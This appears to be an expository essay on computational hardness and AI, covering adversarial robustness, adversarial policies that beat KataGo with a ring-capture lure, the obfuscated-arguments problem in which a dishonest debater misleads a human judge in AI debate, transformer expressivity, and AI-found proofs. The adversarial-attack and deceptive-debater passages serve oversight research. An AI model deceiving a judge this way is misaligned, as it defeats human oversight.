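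Bubeck and colleagues showed that the third explanation is possible by constructing a task for which no statistical query algorithm can efficiently find a robust classifier. Such algorithms learn only from approximate averages of the data. A task of this kind can contain two signals. One input number might be 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. A simple rule then classifies every unaltered example correctly, but an opponent can reverse the answer by changing that number by 0.02. The other signal is large enough to survive such changes, but it lies in a few hidden directions among many that contain only noise. Even along the hidden directions, many of the averages an algorithm could measure are the same as they would be for noise.

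*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption, using tasks in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs tasks in which robust classification is possible but takes too much computation.

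All of these tasks are artificial, so they show that computation can be the obstacle, but not that it is for photographs. Human vision doesn't settle the question either, because although it is evidence that a robust classifier exists, evolution and years of experience may have put far more computation into it than anyone has used to train a network.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go has a fixed board and clear rules, and the best programs play it far better than any person. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker generally plays Go badly. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo doesn't recognise in time is open to capture. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

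Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games. They then alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness.

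More search during play helped but did not solve the problem. When the nine-round defender examined 65,536 positions per move, the last attacker from the training rounds still won 42% of games.

These failures show that a program can be wrong about easy positions that almost never occur in its training games, and that an opponent who moves second can find them. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so the failures are not evidence that the positions are computationally hard.

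### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a question too complex for a human judge. In a simple version, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining subclaim.

Alice can use this procedure to give Bob an intractable problem. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and Alice claims it has no factors. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. But he would have to factor x to find out which one, and Alice does not know either.

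In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater repeatedly added plausible subclaims, each with about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer was wrong. The finished argument almost certainly contained an error, but neither side knew where. An honest argument could depend on just as many steps, so the judge could not tell the two apart.

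Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of choosing one to challenge.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
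4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's errors and loses if she is wrong, by an amount proportional to the error.

If one of ten intervals contains a factor and neither debater knows which, Bob can assign each of Alice's claims a 90% probability. Alice then cannot exploit his uncertainty, and Bob does not have to find the flaw.

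An honest Alice is guaranteed to do well only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most papers on a subject support it. If two thirds do, a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one wrong paper is enough, and ρ is 50. Alice's argument about factors is unstable in the same way, because it fails if any one interval contains a factor.

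The guarantee against a dishonest Alice needs neither assumption, but it holds only on average over questions. Bob also needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so each step must have very few subclaims. The main theorem in the 2025 version had an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

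*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the papers support her, at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4. Over five levels of such arguments, his probability of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

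Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Long arguments that depend on every step therefore still take a lot of work to check this way. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can verify.

### What an opponent cannot do

An opponent also has limited computing power. *Average-Case Complexity* points out that hard instances might exist but be so difficult to generate that nobody encounters them. Gutfreund and colleagues' method rules this out for SAT only if the opponent can compute for longer than the solver. The limit on attackers' computing power did little to protect KataGo, because they needed far less of it than the defenders did.

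Cryptography can increase an agent's advantage over an opponent. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) studies classifiers that are robust only because the attacker's computation is limited. For example, if a trusted camera adds a digital signature to each photograph, an agent can reject altered ones. An opponent with unlimited computing power could forge the signature, but a real opponent probably couldn't.

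An agent can also limit the size of the inputs it accepts. Crosby and Wallach note that the web server Apache accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default. Its method for combining fields takes quadratic time, but for 100 fields that is only on the order of 10,000 steps.

Randomisation helps an agent if each instance is bad for only a few of its random choices, as when it picks a hash function at random. The no-regret guarantee of Hedge also relies on the opponent not knowing which action the agent will draw. But randomisation does not help if an instance is bad for every choice, as pigeonhole formulas are for a CDCL solver with random restarts.

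Noise can limit an opponent too. Suppose an agent must predict whether each of a series of numbers between 0 and 1 is above a hidden threshold, and learns the right answer after each prediction. Starting with 1/2, an opponent always asks about the middle of the interval where the threshold can still lie, and tosses a coin to decide the answer. Some threshold always fits all the answers, but the agent is wrong about 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds.

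If the opponent can choose only a distribution for each number, and no value may be more than 100 times as likely as under an even spread, the agent can run Hedge on a million evenly spaced thresholds. The true threshold lies in a gap one millionth wide, and each new number falls in any given gap with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 rounds, there is about a 99% chance that no gap receives more than ten numbers, in which case the best of the million thresholds makes at most ten mistakes. Hedge makes at most about 263 more on average, so the agent averages fewer than 300 mistakes instead of 5,000.

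*Online Learning* (2011) proposed studying this kind of noise. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) proved that, with noise, an agent can learn any class of yes-or-no rules with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold puts the smaller of two numbers above it and the larger below. Without noise, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force while some rule still fits every answer, and it is infinite for thresholds.

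The main difficulty is that an opponent can base each distribution on what has happened so far. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that standard proofs rely on the inputs being independent. Haghtalab and colleagues get around this by comparing the opponent's numbers with a larger set of independent ones. In the example, one can generate each of the opponent's numbers by drawing numbers uniformly at random and accepting each with a suitable probability that averages 1%. The chance that 2,000 draws produce no accepted number is about two in a billion, so the opponent's sequence almost certainly lies within a larger set of independent numbers, to which the standard proofs apply.

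This theorem limits the number of mistakes, but not the computation needed to avoid them. A learner with many inputs may need far too many candidate rules to run Hedge on all of them. The theorem also requires real noise in the opponent's choices, so it doesn't apply to an opponent who sends exact strings to a server.

### Hard inputs without an enemy

Hard inputs can also become common when nobody wants the agent to fail. *Learning to Sample Hard Instances for Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a program that learns to generate networks on which a given algorithm is slow, so that researchers can improve the algorithm or prepare programming contests. Training that rewards debaters for winning may also favour confusing arguments, even if nobody intends it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings".

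But competition does not always expose an agent's weaknesses. KataGo trained by playing huge numbers of games against itself, yet it did not learn to defend against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

An agent's own optimisation can select bad inputs too. Suppose an agent's estimate of a plan's value is far too high for one plan in a million. If the agent evaluates a single random plan, this hardly matters. If it compares ten million plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, about ten of them will be badly overrated, and it will almost certainly pick one of those.

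A secret hash function would not help here, because the agent is searching for plans that its own estimates rate highly. A second, independent evaluation of the chosen plan would help, because if it also overrates one plan in a million, it has only a one-in-a-million chance of overrating that plan too. But if the agent keeps searching until a plan does well on both evaluations, it can expect to find one that both overrate after about a trillion attempts.

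## What hardness implies for learned systems

A learned system, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from examples instead of from a programmer, so hardness can affect both its training and its use. Training may fail to find good settings for the network, and the trained network may be unable to compute an answer in the time available.

### Learning that is as hard as code breaking

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn efficiently. A class of rules is learnable if a single algorithm does the following:

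A probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm for a class of rules must work for every rule in the class, every distribution of examples and all ε, δ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a program that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples.

Its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the rule and the examples.

Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that learning can be computationally hard even when examples are plentiful. They built a learning task from RSA encryption, in which the receiver publishes an exponent and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. If N is 33 and the exponent is 3, the message 8 becomes 17, the remainder of 8³ = 512 after division by 33, and the message 5 becomes 26. Anyone can produce labelled examples by encrypting their own messages. Here 17 is labelled "even" because it came from 8, and 26 is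 labelled "odd" because it came from 5. The rule behind the labels is simple, because a short program that contains the primes can decrypt every number. But with keys of realistic size, a learner that predicted the labels noticeably better than chance would reveal whether a stranger's message is odd or even, which is known to be enough to recover the whole message.

Kearns and Valiant also included precomputed powers of the encrypted number in each example. This makes decryption simple enough for a neural network with a few layers. So if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks on every distribution, whatever kind of program it outputs. Other assumptions give similar results for simpler rules. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) concerns decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of their inputs, called juntas.

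Learning parity with noise is a more elementary example of a problem assumed to be hard. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a lamp is on exactly when an odd number of the switches in some hidden set are up. The learner must find the hidden set from random switch settings, each paired with a report of the lamp's state that is wrong with probability θ, say 10%. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the standard assumption that, for any fixed θ between 0 and 1/2, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random hidden set with constant probability once the number of switches is large.

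Without errors, Gaussian elimination finds the set from little more than 100 examples. With errors, it fails because it has to add many examples together. A sum of m examples is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2θ)^m / 2,

which is 50.0007% for m = 50. A method by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman adds fewer examples but needs many more to choose from. It divides the switches into four blocks of 25 and adds pairs of examples that agree on a whole block, which cancels that block. After three rounds, each sum combines eight examples, involves only 25 switches and is correct 58% of the time. This takes about 100 million examples for 100 switches, but more than 10³⁸ for 1,000.

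Neural networks usually learn by small adjustments that each reduce the average error a little. This is a poor fit for parity, where the task is to predict whether an unknown set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s, because partly identifying the set doesn't reduce the error. If the set has 50 bits and the inputs are uniformly random, a guess that includes only 49 of them predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

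### One pass and many steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from all the tokens so far. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of consecutive steps used to produce each token does not grow with the length of the input.

Suppose one of five cups hides a ball and the input lists n swaps of two cups. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but a transformer that answers immediately has to find its final position in a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates such as one that outputs the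 majority value of its inputs. The transformer therefore cannot track the ball for every n unless TC⁰ equals the class NC¹, which contains it, and most researchers doubt that the two are equal.

Modern models usually write out a chain of thought before answering. After each swap, for example, the model can write down where the ball is and read it back in its next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much these steps add to what a model can compute.

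| Reasoning steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most problems that need very little memory |
| about n | everything that needs only a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a tighter limit for the second row, which is that standard transformers remain in TC⁰ even with log n steps. It also notes that transformers with unlimited reasoning can simulate any computer.

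Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation by having it simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves back and forth along a tape. Each reasoning step records one move and what the machine wrote. To read a cell, the transformer must find the last step at which the machine was there, but its layers naturally compute averages rather than positions. At cell 3 after 10 steps, it has the numbers 3/10 and 1/10, and at the same cell after 20 steps, it has 3/20 and 1/20. The two pairs have the same ratio, so rescaling them to a standard length makes them equal, and the transformer can match them. The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer.

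With polynomially many steps, a transformer has the same worst-case limits as any other efficient program, so it cannot solve all of SAT unless P = NP. The theorem guarantees only that suitable settings exist, and training may not find them. Whether it does can depend on the form of the training data. In 2022 Noam Wies and colleagues proved that neural networks can learn parities efficiently from examples that include the intermediate results.

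### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

The most ambitious use of such theorems is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They set out to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, and they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data, can use any learning method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. Her problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

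The input is a number K and a way to sample pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D. The task is to find a program of size at most K that, for a random situation s, picks a behaviour from Bₛ with probability at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the number of bits that describe a situation s, B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. She has to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With two behaviours, one of them appropriate, and ε(n) = 1/n², a program for 100-bit situations has to be right only 50.01% of the time.

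The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to this one:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one can sample pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit. Either a small, fast program always predicts y from x, or no small program does more than negligibly better than chance. The task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.
2. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Treat x as a situation and y as the human behaviour, and run the method several times.
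3. Test the resulting programs on new samples.
4. If one of them clearly beats chance, the first case holds. Otherwise the second almost certainly does.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the argument to substantial parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning, because engineers who could build the parts and combine them efficiently would have solved the intractable problem.

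### The unrestricted distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the second step. D is first defined as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method learns from every such distribution, which was already known under standard assumptions. One of these distributions consists of RSA-encrypted numbers labelled by whether the original number is odd, and people cannot predict those labels either.

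The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so it would also show that learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet is intractable. Neural networks have learned to do this successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy notes that the proof would apply even to telling dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two literals per clause.

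One possible way to repair the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour might include the hard distributions. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and carry out long algorithms with pen and paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down, as it does for parity. Without that written work, learning may be impossible for uninteresting reasons, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the built-in preferences that help particular networks learn particular kinds of data.

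His objection defeats the theorem as a result about human-like AI but, as he acknowledges, does not show that human behaviour is learnable. Even a repaired theorem would not establish how large n must be before learning becomes infeasible.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that many arguments against language models amount to claims about learnability, including the argument that they lack a model of the world. He also argues that if no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, and P differs from NP, then humans evolved by an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the task is intractable for every process. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, so its success doesn't show that a laboratory can do the computation, or that recorded behaviour is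 enough to learn from.

### Is complexity a limit on AI at all?

The writer Ramez Naam argued that hard problems make a sudden takeoff in AI capability very unlikely. If designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as those humans. That mind would be about 71% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

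In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern rejects most of the premises behind arguments that computational complexity limits AI. Those premises are that agents face worst cases and need exact answers, that a better agent can solve only slightly larger problems, and that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern argues that an agent can accept approximations, buy more hardware or change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that navigates badly follows barcodes on the floor. Small advantages can also compound, and an AI can be copied many times. On this view, complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent.

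People who see complexity as a soft limit accept most of this but emphasise the computation that better answers require. Packing a suitcase, seating wedding guests and timetabling exams are all versions of NP-hard problems. A rough answer takes little computation, but each improvement may require doubling it, and nobody can keep doubling it for long. One answer is that few people want a perfectly packed suitcase, and that an AI can call a specialised solver when a better solution matters.

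Keith Adams gives hardness a much larger role in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He points out that no theorem bounds what "intelligence" can do, because the word has no technical definition, while hardness results apply to every solver, however clever. He suggests using hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers do with eavesdroppers, and expects that naturally occurring hard problems will confine them anyway. He wants the case for banning AI research to be stated as rigorously as a theorem in complexity theory before governments impose a ban.

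Adams's examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, SAT and knapsack. These are often easy in practice, whereas a problem that serves as a barrier, like a code, has to be hard on almost every instance. His confidence that strong AI will not threaten cryptography also looks less justified now that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their models found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

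A complexity theorist can accept Gwern's points about constants and averages and still think he underrates hardness. Many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and agents can't always work around them. It may be impossible for any AI to predict how the world will respond to a political manoeuvre. Two people with simple devices that only edit and encrypt text could keep a secret from a far more intelligent system, as long as it can't access the devices. Gwern replies that real attackers target the devices. AI systems may also improve themselves slowly if designing better AI is hard enough.

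Much of the disagreement disappears once each side says whether it means perfect performance or an advantage over rivals. Computing the winner from an arbitrary Go position may be beyond any physical computer, but a Go program only has to play better than its opponent, and hardness limits the opponent too.

The size of an agent's advantage depends on whether it comes from hardware or algorithms. With a budget of 4 × 10¹¹ steps, the 3-SAT algorithm with the best proven worst-case bound at realistic sizes, about 1.307ⁿ steps, can handle any formula with 100 variables. A rival with the same algorithm and a million times the computing power can handle 152. An agent with the original budget and a simple method that takes 1.84ⁿ steps can handle only 44. Multiplying the computing power by a given factor adds a fixed number of variables, while a better algorithm multiplies the number. Whether the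 gap between 100 and 152 is slight depends on the stakes. If breaking a lock requires solving a formula with 120 variables, only the rival is guaranteed to break it within its budget.

### Language models on SAT

Rishi Hazra and colleagues tested language models on random 3-SAT in 2024, using formulas with at most ten variables. They presented some formulas as clauses and others as the task of choosing a menu to suit people's likes and dislikes. GPT-4 did well when there were few clauses per variable and much worse near the satisfiability threshold, where backtracking solvers also do worse. It did considerably better when it translated the problem for a conventional solver instead of solving it directly. In a 2025 version of the study, every model's accuracy still fell near the threshold, but DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed signs of having learned to search.

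NP-hardness does not explain these failures. A ten-variable formula at the threshold has about 43 clauses, so trying all 1,024 assignments takes at most about 44,000 clause checks, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The models failed because they did not carry out a reliable procedure such as brute-force search or backtracking.

Also in 2025, Chang Yang and colleagues introduced a benchmark that generates instances of 25 NP-complete problems at any size. When they made the instances large enough, every model they tested scored below 10%. A benchmark with no size limit can never be completely solved, even if it tests only long multiplication, so the useful measure is the size at which a given model starts to fail. That size has been rising. In the planning tests described earlier, GPT-4.1 solved few tasks, but the 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outperformed the best classical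 planner.

### Neural optimisers and a greedy rule

Some researchers train neural networks to produce solutions directly. In 2022, Martin Schuetz and colleagues reported that a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections between points in a graph, matched or outperformed existing solvers on problems with up to millions of variables. One of these problems was Independent Set, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible with no two of them connected.

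Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi compared a learned system with a few-line greedy rule that repeatedly chooses the point with the fewest remaining neighbours, then deletes it and its neighbours. On the same kind of random networks, the greedy rule found much larger sets of points with no two neighbours, and with a million points it was about 10,000 times faster. They concluded that researchers should test new methods on instances known to be hard, since a comparison on easy ones proves little.

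Later methods have had the same difficulty. In 2025 Yikai Wu, Haoyu Zhao and Sanjeev Arora compared the leading neural methods for Independent Set with KaMIS, a conventional solver. KaMIS consistently outperformed them on a single processor, even on random networks like those used to train them, and some of the neural methods often did worse than the greedy rule. One neural method chose points in much the same order as the greedy rule. In 2026 a group that included Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi published a set of hard random benchmarks, on which classical algorithms still outperformed graph neural networks.

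Learned systems have done better on hard search problems when they write an algorithm for an ordinary computer to run, as with the SAT solvers that language models have written or improved. A solver can backtrack millions of times, which is impossible for a network that commits to each choice in turn.

### Four thousand open problems

Finding proofs is a hard search problem too. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed proof. It is NP-hard because "this formula is satisfiable" has a short proof exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Without a length limit, no algorithm can solve the problem.

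On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released proofs by an internal model, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covers 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave the model. The model completely solved 63% of these, or about 6% of the original list, and solved another 27% in special cases. Of the 372, 42% had a full proof in Lean. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples.

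OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, including them raises the average to about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. There are about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of 3,000 characters, so the model was clearly not searching blindly.

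Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve many of these problems, some for decades. The release is therefore strong evidence that a learned system can, with moderate resources, find proofs for problems that people have long failed to solve. In the terms of the dispute over AI, it demonstrates an advantage over human mathematicians.

This result is much weaker evidence about how hard proof search typically is, because the problems are not a random sample. Mathematicians pose problems that connect to existing theory and that they hope someone will solve. The success rate also depends heavily on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, compared with 9% here. The unsolved problems don't show where the limit lies either, because some may have no proof of reasonable length and others may have a short one that the model missed.

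In one of the results, the model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. This limit also applies to the model, so it may solve many individual equations but cannot have a general method for deciding all of them.

Some statements are easy to write down and have short proofs, but no publicly known method can find those proofs in practice. For example, someone could multiply two secret 300-digit primes and publish the product with the claim that its smaller prime factor ends in 3. If the claim is true, the two factors and short certificates that they are prime prove it in a few pages.
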